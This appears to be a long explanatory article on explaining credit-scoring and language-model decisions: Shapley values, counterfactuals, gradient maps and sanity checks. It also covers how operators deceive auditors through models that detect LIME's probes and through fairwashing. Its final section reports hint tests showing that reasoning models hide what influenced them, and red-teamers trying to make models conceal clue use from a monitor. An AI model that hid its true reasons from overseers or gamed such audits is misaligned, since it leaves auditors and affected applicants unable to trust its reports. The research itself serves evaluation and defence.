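Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive contributions with all three of these properties: they sum to the model's output, a missing input contributes zero, and an input's contribution never shrinks if the model changes so that the input's effect stays the same or grows in every combination. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee these properties. But the proof takes the value function v as given, so it leaves open how to run a model on an applicant whose debts are unknown.

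Thirty inputs have 2³⁰ combinations, or more than a billion, so Kernel SHAP estimates the Shapley values from a sample of combinations, using a regression like LIME's but with different weights. Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees, so it suits the lender's model. FastSHAP trains a neural network to predict the Shapley values directly.

### Filling in the missing input

The model can't run without a debt figure, so one has to be filled in when only income is known. The 0.40 in the table is the average score the model gives when this applicant's income is combined with the debts of applicants from the whole population. Shapley values calculated this way are called marginal or interventional.

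The lender could instead take the debts only from applicants with similar incomes, which gives conditional, or observational, Shapley values. If low earners in this population tend to owe more, the average score for income alone falls, say to 0.20. Suppose debt alone still gives 0.35, although with real data this score would usually change too.

- Income: ½ (0.20 − 0.50) + ½ (0.10 − 0.35) = −0.275
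- Debt: ½ (0.35 − 0.50) + ½ (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.125

Income is now the main reason, although the model, the applicant and the score are the same. A low income now implies high debts, so part of debt's earlier share goes to income.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that each convention suits a different purpose. Marginal values are true to the model, because an input the model doesn't use always gets zero. Conditional values can give such an input a nonzero value, as *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) demonstrates with a two-input example. In lending terms, suppose a model gives a score of 1 for high incomes and 0 for low ones, half of all applicants have high incomes, and the type of postcode matches the income group 90 per cent of the time. A high earner in a matching postcode scores 0.5 points above average, and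 the conditional method attributes 0.2 of those points to the postcode, even though changing the postcode would not change the score.

Chen and colleagues tested both conventions on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the population average in that order. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result follows partly from the setup, because in a linear model an input's marginal value equals the change from setting it to the average. The test confirms that marginal values describe the model, but provides little evidence about what would help a real applicant.

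The drawback of marginal values is that they depend on impossible applicants, such as someone who earns 1,000 euros a month and has monthly repayments of 1,500. The model has never been trained on such cases. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) also examined a version that draws every missing input separately, which creates even more impossible combinations. The analysts in its study rated that version the clearest, so their ratings of clarity are a poor guide to which convention is sound.

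Conditional values stay closer to realistic cases and are true to the data. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking found more of the 40. Sharing credit among related inputs is useful for researchers who want to find the genes rather than explain one model. It can also help an auditor. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that credit for an unused input can reveal a proxy, as in redlining, where lenders use neighbourhood in place of race. But the true conditional distributions are unknown, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that they have to be estimated across the combinations of inputs.

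Specialists still disagree about which values to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites one group that recommends marginal values for almost every use and another that prefers conditional values for risk management. Recent releases of Tree SHAP use marginal values by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). The case for marginal values is stronger for a refusal letter, because the letter has to give reasons that the model actually applied. Conditional values are more useful for finding proxies.

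### Choosing the comparison applicants

Both versions start from the average applicant. Nair and colleagues instead explain a refusal by comparing the applicant with one the lender accepted. Their method, Baseline Shapley, runs the model on every combination of the two applicants' values. With two inputs, this takes four runs and no averaging over a population.

As with the scorecard, the choice of comparison often changes the main reason. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records and compared each declined applicant with 50 accepted ones who had only just passed. Using the 50 most similar to the applicant instead of a random 50 changed the main reason in 32 per cent of cases. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed it in only about 7 per cent.

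One simulated applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53 per cent of the available credit. The table breaks down the gap in estimated risk, in log-odds.

| Source of the gap | Compared with a random 50 | Compared with the most similar 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue accounts | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Use of credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Everything else | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Total | 1.76 | 1.75 |

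The random group also used 53 per cent of its credit on average, so credit use could not explain the gap. Everyone in the similar group also had an overdue account, but on average used only 27 per cent of their credit. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large. Both explanations are accurate, but the second is probably more useful to the applicant, who can pay down a balance but can't undo a late payment. In the United States, the official interpretations of Regulation B describe comparisons both with all applicants and with those at or slightly above the passing score, so the lender has to choose.

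Sudjianto and Burakov also keep related inputs together. Credit use is the balance divided by the limit, so changing one of the three alone would create an impossible record. Grouping the inputs into six blocks also reduces the number of combinations to 64 for each comparison applicant. But if the credit block has a large share, the lender still can't tell from it whether to name the balance or the limit in the letter.

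### Gradients for images and text

A gradient measures how much the output would change if one input changed slightly. In a neural network, one backward calculation through the layers gives the gradients for all the inputs. For a scanned payslip, this produces a number for every pixel, which software can display as a heat map. The map might show that the model responds to the employer's logo instead of the salary. For text, the software calculates gradients for the numbers that represent each token, then combines them into one value per token.

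A plain gradient can miss an input that mattered. Suppose an output equals x up to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, even though x produced the whole output. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline b to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in this example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The result is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output.

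The baseline affects the answer here too. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.3 and the gradient is always positive. The pixel raises the output compared with a black image, but lowers the output compared with an average image whose brightness is 0.5. DeepLIFT, a related method that Lundberg and Lee describe, also needs a reference input that the user considers uninformative.

Gradients are no help with the lender's scoring model. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

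### Searching for a counterfactual

To find a counterfactual explanation, a program looks for an altered application x′ that is as close as possible to the real one, x, and that the model would accept:

minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 0.60

A counterfactual search changes the inputs, reruns the model, discards the versions that still fail, and ranks the rest by their distance d from the original inputs. For application 5120, it might find three candidates.

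| Change | Monthly income | Debts | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower debts | 2,100 | 6,000 | 0.61 | 1.50 |
| Higher income | 3,400 | 15,000 | 0.60 | 1.63 |
| Some of both | 2,500 | 10,000 | 0.62 | 1.33 |

A euro of monthly income isn't comparable with a euro of debt, so the program divides each change by the typical spread among applicants, here 800 euros for income and 6,000 for debts. The mixed change has a distance of 400/800 + 5,000/6,000 = 1.33 and ranks first. If the lender measured the spread in a different group and got 9,000 for debts, lower debts would rank first, with a distance of 1.00 compared with 1.06 for the mixed change. The letter could then read, "With debts of 6,000 euros instead of 15,000, we would have accepted you."

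An application can cross the border between refusal and acceptance at many points, so many answers are valid. Some programs rank answers by how few inputs they change. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 25-year-old who earns 25,000 euros. One valid counterfactual is to earn 40,000 euros more and be ten years older. Another is to be 45 years older on the same income, which ranks best under that rule because only the age differs. The lender should fix its ranking rule in advance, for the same reason as with the scorecard's comparison.

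The altered application must therefore be plausible and actionable as well as close to the original. It is plausible if it resembles real applications. A version with debts of 6,000 euros but the monthly repayments of someone who owes 15,000 would be implausible. It is actionable if the applicant can make the changes. Nobody can become younger, and years in a job increase only with time. Nair and colleagues suggest searching only among the inputs that an applicant can change more easily. They also warn that the border is an estimate from data. An applicant who repays 9,000 euros to reach a score of 0.61 might get 0.59 after the lender's next yearly retraining of the model.

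Changing an input in the model is also different from changing the applicant's situation, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out about marginal Shapley values. A new job might raise the applicant's income to 3,400 euros but reset their years in the job to zero, which would matter in the full thirty-input model. An applicant could also borrow 9,000 euros from a relative to repay the bank. Their recorded debts would fall to 6,000 euros and the model would accept the application, but they would still owe 15,000 and might be no more likely to repay, because the model learned which borrowers tended to repay without learning what made them able to. The letter should therefore describe what the lender would have decided that day, without promising that the change will make the loan affordable.

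### Costs for trees, scans and language models

Explaining the scoring model takes little computing time. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. At that speed, explaining 20,000 refusals a year would take about 17 hours of computing. An explanation for an image network took around ten minutes. Hardware has improved since then, but the number of runs remains a problem for large models. Computing a gradient takes only about as much work as three ordinary runs, so gradient methods are usually the practical choice for large images. Grad-CAM, which *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) lists among influential methods, uses gradients from a late layer to produce a coarse map of the image.

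The lender can't calculate gradients because it has no access to the weights of its rented language model, but it can delete parts of a document and rerun the agent. Suppose the agent recorded an income of 3,100 euros from a bank statement with 40 lines, and each run uses 3,000 tokens at an assumed price of 3 euros per million. Running the full statement once and then deleting each line in turn takes 41 runs and costs about 37 cents. LIME with 5,000 altered copies would cost 45 euros, and exact Shapley values would need about a trillion runs. The agent's answers can vary between runs, so each test may need to be repeated several times.

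Deleting one line at a time misses the influence of anything that appears twice. If two lines contain the false figure, removing only one changes nothing. When the lender suspects a particular passage, such as hidden white text, it can remove every copy and rerun the agent. This counterfactual test of one suspicion is often the easiest way to get a useful explanation of what a language model did with a document.

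### What lenders use

Attribution is common in finance. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms, 81 per cent of those that used AI also used an explainability method, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*. The most popular methods were feature importance, which ranks inputs by their overall influence on the model, and Shapley values. The survey covered all kinds of financial AI, so it doesn't show how many lenders use these methods in refusal letters.

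The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) gives more detail on credit scoring, though it relies on a small sample and the banks' own accounts. Ten of the 13 banks used AI for scoring, and none used generative AI for it, citing development time, cost and trustworthiness. Most banks said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, partly by measuring each input's contribution. Some could name the risk factors behind an output but couldn't explain the decision process in detail. Staff usually made the final decision, except on some small retail loans, but at some banks the "human in the loop" only explained the decision to customers who asked. The banks had no common understanding of what explainability means in practice.

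## Checking whether an explanation is true to the model

LIME, SHAP and heat maps always produce an explanation, even when it has little to do with how the model reached its decision. The lender can't judge the explanation by whether it makes sense, because "high debts" would be a sensible reason for almost any refusal. The lender has to test the explanation method itself, much as it tests safeguards by attacking them.

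### Scrambling what the model has learned

An explanation of what a model has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to design two tests of the heat maps used to explain image networks. In one, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the new heat maps with the originals. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the false labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

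Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while it calculates the gradient, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any learning. A person would easily accept such a map, because the outline of a bird looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird". Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird stayed visible in its maps after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs, which separate evidence for the answer from evidence against it, no longer matched the originals.

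The verdict also depends on how the tester measures similarity. Suppose three patches of an image have importance scores of 5, 6 and 7, and after randomisation they have 7, 6 and 5. The ranking is now reversed, but the cosine similarity, a common measure of whether two lists of numbers point the same way, is still high:

(5×7 + 6×6 + 7×5) / (5² + 6² + 7²) = 106/110 ≈ 0.96

*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a real case of this in a network for medical images. After full randomisation, the network's built-in explanation kept a cosine similarity of 0.963, but the rank correlation turned negative. Only 10.9 per cent of the most important patches stayed the same, about what chance would give. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the measures disagreed in the opposite direction. Randomising the last three layers of an image network left one method's ranking of pixels almost unchanged, with a correlation of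 about 1.00, while a measure of visual similarity fell to roughly 0.5. A refusal letter depends on which reasons rank highest, so the lender should compare rankings.

The lender's scoring model is made of decision trees, which have no layers to randomise, but the lender can shuffle the labels instead. It would randomly reassign "repaid" and "defaulted" among past loans, retrain the model, and explain the same applications again. If debt is still given as the main reason as often as before, the explanation method is describing the applicants' data rather than what the model learned from it.

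*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers routinely make such comparisons. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance. The lender could make the same mistake. If each of its thirty inputs has a 5 per cent chance of looking important by accident, an average of 1.5 inputs will look important by accident.

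*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient. A program that coloured pixels according to a hash of the weights would explain nothing, but it would pass because any change to the weights would change the picture.

### Removing the inputs that an explanation blames

If debt was the main reason for refusing application 5120, removing the debt figure should change the score more than removing the income. In the two-input example, SHAP attributed −0.225 to debt and −0.175 to income. Replacing the applicant's debt with other applicants' debts raises the average score from 0.10 to 0.40, while replacing the income raises it only to 0.35, so the ranking passes this test. With images, testers often start from a blurred picture and restore the pixels in order of importance. The score should rise quickly if the order is right.

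These tests share a weakness with the explanations they check. When a test removes an input, it must put something in its place, and the result may be an impossible applicant to whom the model responds oddly. A test that fills the gap the same way as an explanation method will also favour that method. *qZACH-ViT* treats two methods' strong removal scores with caution for a different reason. By some measures, the methods' maps had barely changed when the model's weights were randomised.

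In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) tested something closer to what an applicant wants to know. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (including one on credit approval) and three of images. For 20 examples per dataset, they raised and lowered one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range. They then tried to predict from the attribution alone whether raising the input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all.

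Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images. In SHAP's defense, it compares an applicant with the average and was never meant to predict the effects of small changes, but an applicant who reads that debt lowered the score will assume that less debt would raise it.

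### When runs and methods disagree

LIME, Kernel SHAP and many counterfactual searches draw random samples, so two runs on the same application can give different reasons. The lender can explain each of a hundred refusals twenty times and count how often the main reason changes. If it changes often, either the method needs more samples or the top two reasons are too close to separate, in which case the letter should give both.

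In January 2026, Hinns and colleagues measured this variation on a public dataset for DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals. Changing the search's random seed, the number that determines its random choices, changed the average results more than retraining the model with a new seed did. Switching to another of DiCE's search methods changed them even more.

Disagreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is wrong, since LIME describes the effect of small changes near the applicant and SHAP describes the gap from the average. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that methods can also disagree because a model's inputs and outputs often fit several incompatible explanations equally well, so more sampling can't settle which is right. Agreement is only weak evidence that the methods are right, because two methods that test the model on the same impossible applicants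 can make the same mistake.

### Planting a flaw

The most direct check is to build a model with a known fault and see whether the explanation reveals it. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for LIME in 2016. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow, and LIME's explanations highlighted the snow.

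The lender could copy its past loan records, add a meaningless input such as the last digit of the application number, and alter the outcomes so that every loan whose number ends in 7 was repaid. After retraining the model on this copy, it would change the digit in some applications to confirm that the score changes. Then it would check whether SHAP ranks the digit highly for applications ending in 7. It could repeat the test with a weaker pattern, such as a repayment rate only two percentage points higher, to find out how small a flaw SHAP still detects. However, a real flaw spread over several related inputs would be harder to find than the planted one.

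### Why attributions can't settle what a change would do

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains the poor results in their experiments. It applies to every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score being explained and the average score. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate curves, each input's attribution depends only on that input's curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

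The problem appears even in models with a single input. The three below use only income and are applied to someone who earns 2,100 euros a month.

| Model | Score at 2,100 euros | Score at 2,200 euros | Average score of all applicants | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.40 |

The models score incomes near 2,100 euros differently, but slight differences at much higher incomes offset this and keep the average at 0.50. Completeness then forces the attribution to be −0.40 for every model. A raise of 100 euros would help the applicant under model A, hurt them under B and do nothing under C, and nobody could tell which from the attribution.

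The theorem extends this to many inputs. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether the model behaves like A or like B. Their share of correct answers for the hardest A-type model and their share for the hardest B-type model can't add up to more than 1, a total they could also reach by tossing a coin.

The proof assumes that the comparison group includes people whose input lies outside the small range in question, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the model belongs to a family flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere. Neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't, and attributions work well for linear models. The theorem doesn't formally cover the lender's trees, because they change in steps and the proof uses functions made of straight sloping pieces. But the example in the table works just as well with steps.

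This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads about any particular model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For a simple family of one-input curves, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls it unsurprising that a simple summary fails on complex models, but claims that attribution to single inputs fails even on very simple functions if they contain one group of correlated inputs. It proposes attributing the output to groups of inputs instead, as Sudjianto and Burakov did with credit records.

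Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. This can take a very large number of runs when many inputs vary together. In their example with ten inputs, detecting whether the output is sensitive to a 5 per cent change took about 20,000 runs for a success rate of over 90 per cent. The lender needs far fewer runs if only debt varies and the model is made of trees. The score can then change only at the debt levels where some tree splits, so if the trees contain 800 such levels, 801 runs are enough to find exactly how this applicant's score depends on debt.

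### Why a simpler stand-in must err somewhere

A different theorem, from *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025), concerns explanations that imitate the whole model. The explanation is a function g that stands in for the model f, and the complexity K of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, g and f give different answers on at least one input.

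If g and f agreed on every input, they would be the same function. The short program for g would then also compute f, so f could not be more complex than g.

Suppose a model accepts applicants with debts of up to 12,000 euros, and also those with debts of up to 15,000 who have been in their job for more than ten years. The explanation "it accepts debts of up to 12,000 euros" is simpler but wrong about someone who owes 14,000 after eleven years in the job. If no such person ever applies, the explanation is right about every real applicant. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a commentary on Rao's work, stresses that the theorem guarantees an error only somewhere among all possible inputs, which may be far from any that the system receives in use. The commentary adds that this is reassuring only while the applicants stay the same.

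A model can be large without being complex in Rao's sense. A network with a billion weights may compute a rule that fits on one page, in which case a short, perfect explanation exists. Nobody can calculate K in general, so the lender can't use the theorem to find out whether its own model has such an explanation.

Some of Rao's further claims go too far. He states a minimum error for explanations of every smooth function, but a constant function is smooth and a single number reproduces it exactly. He also argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, understandable explanations and negligible error. That is a problem for a rule that demands a simple copy of the whole model, but the European right to an explanation concerns a decision about one person. A sentence such as "with debts of 6,000 euros, we would have accepted you" can be short and exactly true. Rao also shows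 that explanations of a limited region can be much simpler than those of the whole model.

### Models that behave well when tested

Now suppose the lender is dishonest. It refuses people because of their postcode and wants to hide this from an auditor who uses LIME. Many of LIME's altered copies of an application resemble no real applicant, so the lender can train a small classifier to recognise them and build it into the model. The model then scores real applications by postcode and artificial ones by debts. LIME's explanation that debts determined the score is correct for nearly all the outputs it collected. Hinns and colleagues cite research from 2020 that deceived LIME and SHAP in this way, as do Popoola and Sheppard.

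Huang and Hooker describe a more recent version, from research on insurance prices that they published with Xin in 2025. It targeted the partial dependence plot, which shows how the average prediction changes with one input. To calculate the value for age 20, a program sets every customer's age to 20, leaves the rest of each record unchanged, and averages the predictions. Many of the resulting records are unrealistic, such as a 20-year-old with decades of driving experience.

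An invented example shows how to exploit this. Of 1,000 customers, 100 have records that could belong to a 20-year-old, and the model charges real 20-year-olds 900 euros, while the average price at other ages is 500. To flatten the plot, the model has to charge the 900 absurd customers a price y that brings the average down to 500:

(100 × 900 + 900 × y) / 1,000 = 500, so y ≈ 456 euros

No real customer pays 456 euros for this reason, but the plot now shows no effect of age. In the study, the altered model looked neutral on age even though its predictions for real policyholders barely changed. Huang and Hooker advise companies to treat such plots as signals rather than proof, and to compare the model's outputs for real groups of customers.

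### Fairwashing

An operator can also leave the model unchanged and explain it with a simpler, misleading one. Fairwashing means presenting an explanation that makes a model look fairer than it is. The operator trains a simple, readable model to agree with the black box as often as possible while treating two groups alike. Many simple models agree with the black box about equally well, so the operator can usually find one that looks fair.

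If the disadvantaged group is small, a stand-in can hide the disparity while losing very little accuracy. Suppose the black box refuses 40 per cent of 1,000 applicants in a minority group and 20 per cent of 9,000 others. A stand-in could copy every decision about the 9,000 and change 200 of the 400 refusals in the minority group to acceptances. It would then refuse 20 per cent of each group and still agree with the black box on 98 per cent of all applications.

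An auditor can look for fairwashing by measuring agreement separately for each group. Here it would be 100 per cent for the majority and 80 per cent for the minority. Hinns and colleagues caution that such gaps are only a hint, because any imperfect stand-in will fit some groups better than others. They add that no known method rules out fairwashing in general.

### Picking a convenient counterfactual

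An operator can mislead people with counterfactual explanations without saying anything false. Hinns and colleagues imagine a rejected applicant, Alice, who is told that she would have been accepted with 10,000 euros more income and two more years of work. That is true, but so is "if you had identified as male, you would have been accepted". The lender had said it preferred explanations that change the fewest inputs, so it should have given her the one about gender. Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as giving an explanation that is not the best one under the operator's own ranking rule.

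They then examined how well an outside auditor could detect it, given three levels of access.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| The full stated procedure, with code, seeds and ranking rule | Whether each explanation is the best one under that procedure, but not whether the operator tried others first |
| Part of the procedure, for example without the seeds | Little, because ordinary random variation can hide the selection |
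| Only the explanations | Almost nothing, unless they contradict a claim about the model |

Even an auditor with full access may miss a deceptive explanation. In one test, the operator claimed to choose the counterfactual with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. The first ten cases did not expose this, because each chosen counterfactual had as few changes as the best alternative. Among the first 100, eight had more changes than the stated rule allowed. At that rate, a random sample of ten would miss the deception about 43 per cent of the time (0.92¹⁰), and an auditor would need 36 cases for a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

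To study partial access, Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE 200 times on the same 500 cases, with and without the ban on sensitive inputs. The ban did not always make the explanations worse, so an auditor might miss it by checking only whether explanations are worse than they should be. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the explanations with the ban needed fewer changes on average than those without it. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first counterfactual it finds, and a smaller search sometimes leads it to a better one.

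An auditor who sees only explanations can catch an operator who lies about the type of model. For instance, if the explanations show that a higher income helps women and hurts men, they can't all come from a linear model whose only inputs are income and gender.

Because detection is unreliable, Hinns and colleagues would rather restrict the operator's choices in advance, through agreed standards for each industry on search methods, ranking rules and seeds. The lender could calculate the seed from the application number, so that no employee can keep rerunning the search until a harmless reason appears. An auditor would still need to check that the lender adopted the rule before seeing any results.

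### How people respond to explanations

A faithful explanation is of little use to loan officers if it doesn't help them spot wrong decisions. Ribeiro and colleagues showed the wolf classifier to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. The students saw ten predictions, including a husky in snow that the classifier had called a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations, and three did afterward. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Loan officers may well benefit less, because the students knew the field, the flaw was easy to see, and there was no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations.

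The opposite risk is over-reliance, in which people accept wrong outputs because they come with a reason. The lender would need to test for this with cases the model gets wrong as well as cases it gets right. Suppose officers review 100 applications, 20 of which the model misjudged, with these results.

| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs caught | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 78 |
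| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |

In this invented trial, explanations raise the total number of correct decisions, but the officers catch fewer than half as many errors as before. If the lender employs the officers to catch errors, the explanations have made them worse at their job. Another group of officers could receive explanations from the model with shuffled labels. If those officers accept the model's outputs just as often, the explanations persuade people without informing them.

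Asking officers whether they find an explanation helpful cannot replace such a trial, as the analysts' clarity ratings in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* showed.

### A wrong explanation can still lead to a bug

Despite these failures, developers have a good reason to keep post-hoc explanations, though Rudin would probably advise the lender to drop them altogether. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, despite its criticism, takes the pragmatic view that explanations are models and should be judged by how well they help people predict and control a system. By that standard, an explanation may be useful even if it is only roughly right.

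If LIME reports that the hour at which an application arrived affects its score, the developer can change the hour in a thousand real applications and rerun them. If the scores change, the bug is real, even if LIME misjudged the size of the effect. Otherwise, the developer has lost only an hour of work. Even if nine out of ten such leads are false, the tenth may reveal a fault that the accuracy figures didn't show, as when LIME revealed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting".

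This defence works only for faults that the explanation points to. If the postcode never appears in LIME's explanations, that is not evidence that the model ignores it, so the developer has to test this by varying the postcode directly. Applicants can't rerun the model, so before the lender sends a letter giving debts as the reason for a refusal, it should rerun the application with lower debts and confirm that the decision changes.

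## Using a language model's written reasoning as evidence

The scoring model can't explain its outputs, but the lender's language model, like many others, writes out its reasoning before it answers. This text is called the chain of thought. Suppose the lender lets the agent choose whether an application goes straight to scoring or first to a loan officer, who checks the documents by hand. For application 5120, the agent writes that the payslip is two months older than the bank statement and that the employer's name is spelled two ways. It then chooses the manual check, and the lender would like to file this text as the reason.

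The text can't be the reason for refusing the loan, because the scoring model made that decision. It may be the reason for the manual check, but nobody can tell by reading it whether it is faithful or merely plausible.

Researchers often overlook this difference. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against treating chains of thought as a way to interpret the model. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them this way. Among medical AI papers, 16 of 42 did so.

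### Reasoning the model needs and reasoning written to fit

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token. If a task needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. To add up twelve months of deposits in two currencies, the agent probably needs to write out the subtotals, and a wrong subtotal will usually lead to a wrong total. But the agent may not need any written steps to decide that a file looks suspicious. It may have settled on the manual check before writing anything, in which case the text only has to lead up to that answer.

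One way to test whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning is to alter or remove that reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied widely between tasks. The lender may not be able to edit its rented model's reasoning, but it may be able to switch it off. If the agent still makes the same choice in 490 of 500 files, its choices rarely depend on the written reasoning.

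Contradictory answers are another warning sign. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) studied ordinary questions and found that models sometimes gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions, defending it with a different argument each time. The lender could ask the agent in separate runs whether a file needs a manual check and whether the file can safely skip one. If the agent often argues for "yes" both times, it is fitting its arguments to an answer it has already chosen.

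### The hint test

The standard test of faithfulness plants an influence and checks whether the model mentions it.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of these mention the hint in the reasoning.

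The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that cues such as an expert's suggested answer changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied it to two reasoning models, with six kinds of hint. Young later ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times.

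| Model | Tested by | Switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic, 2025 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Anthropic, 2025 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Young, 2026 | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young, 2026 | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Young, 2026 | 84.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Young, 2026 | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young, 2026 | 39.7% |

DeepSeek-R1's two results show how much the rate depends on the set-up. Young used more explicit hints and a looser standard for what counts as mentioning one, and the model may have changed between the tests. The rate also depends on the judge. For Qwen3.5-27B, keyword matching combined with three other models as judges gave 98.9 per cent instead of 68.3. The lender therefore can't apply a published rate to its own agent.

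The kind of hint also made a large difference. Models acknowledged hints presented as a stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, but a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5 per cent of the time. A postcode in an address line is less conspicuous than a stolen answer key, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often a model would acknowledge using one. Longer reasoning isn't a sign that a model has disclosed what it used, since in Anthropic's tests reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

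A model that switches to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint may not have used it, because models also change their answers by chance. When researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 science questions twice without any hint, 16 of the 52 answers that were wrong the first time were right the second time. If a hint had pointed to those 16 correct answers, the test would have wrongly counted the changes as cases where the model used the hint without mentioning it.

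*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the more basic objection that leaving out a hint is not the same as reasoning unfaithfully, since a model's internal computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step account. This is a good reason not to dismiss all written reasoning, but it doesn't help the lender much, because a filed reason that omits what changed the outcome is defective whatever caused the omission.

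### Tasks that are too hard without written reasoning

The results are much better when a model has to work out a clue before using it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) replaced multiple-choice questions with hard maths problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts, then supplied one of 131 clues. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others required a calculation, such as counting the characters in a sentence and adding 3.

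METR examined 21,272 runs in which the models needed written reasoning to use the clue. It found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and it wasn't certain about those three.

METR also had another model read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the first model had used one. This detector caught 99.3 per cent of the runs with a clue and cleared 96.2 per cent of those without. It did almost as well on clues that were simple enough to use without written reasoning, probably because the text contained no real solution to the maths problem. Expert prompters from Gray Swan spent 119 hours trying to make models hide their use of clues, but the detector still caught the models.

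The set-up was artificial because METR told the models to use the clues, which they otherwise tended to ignore. The runs with and without clues also used different prompts, which may have made them easier to tell apart. A detector that wrongly flags 3.8 per cent of harmless cases would give the lender 1,900 false alarms in 50,000 applications.

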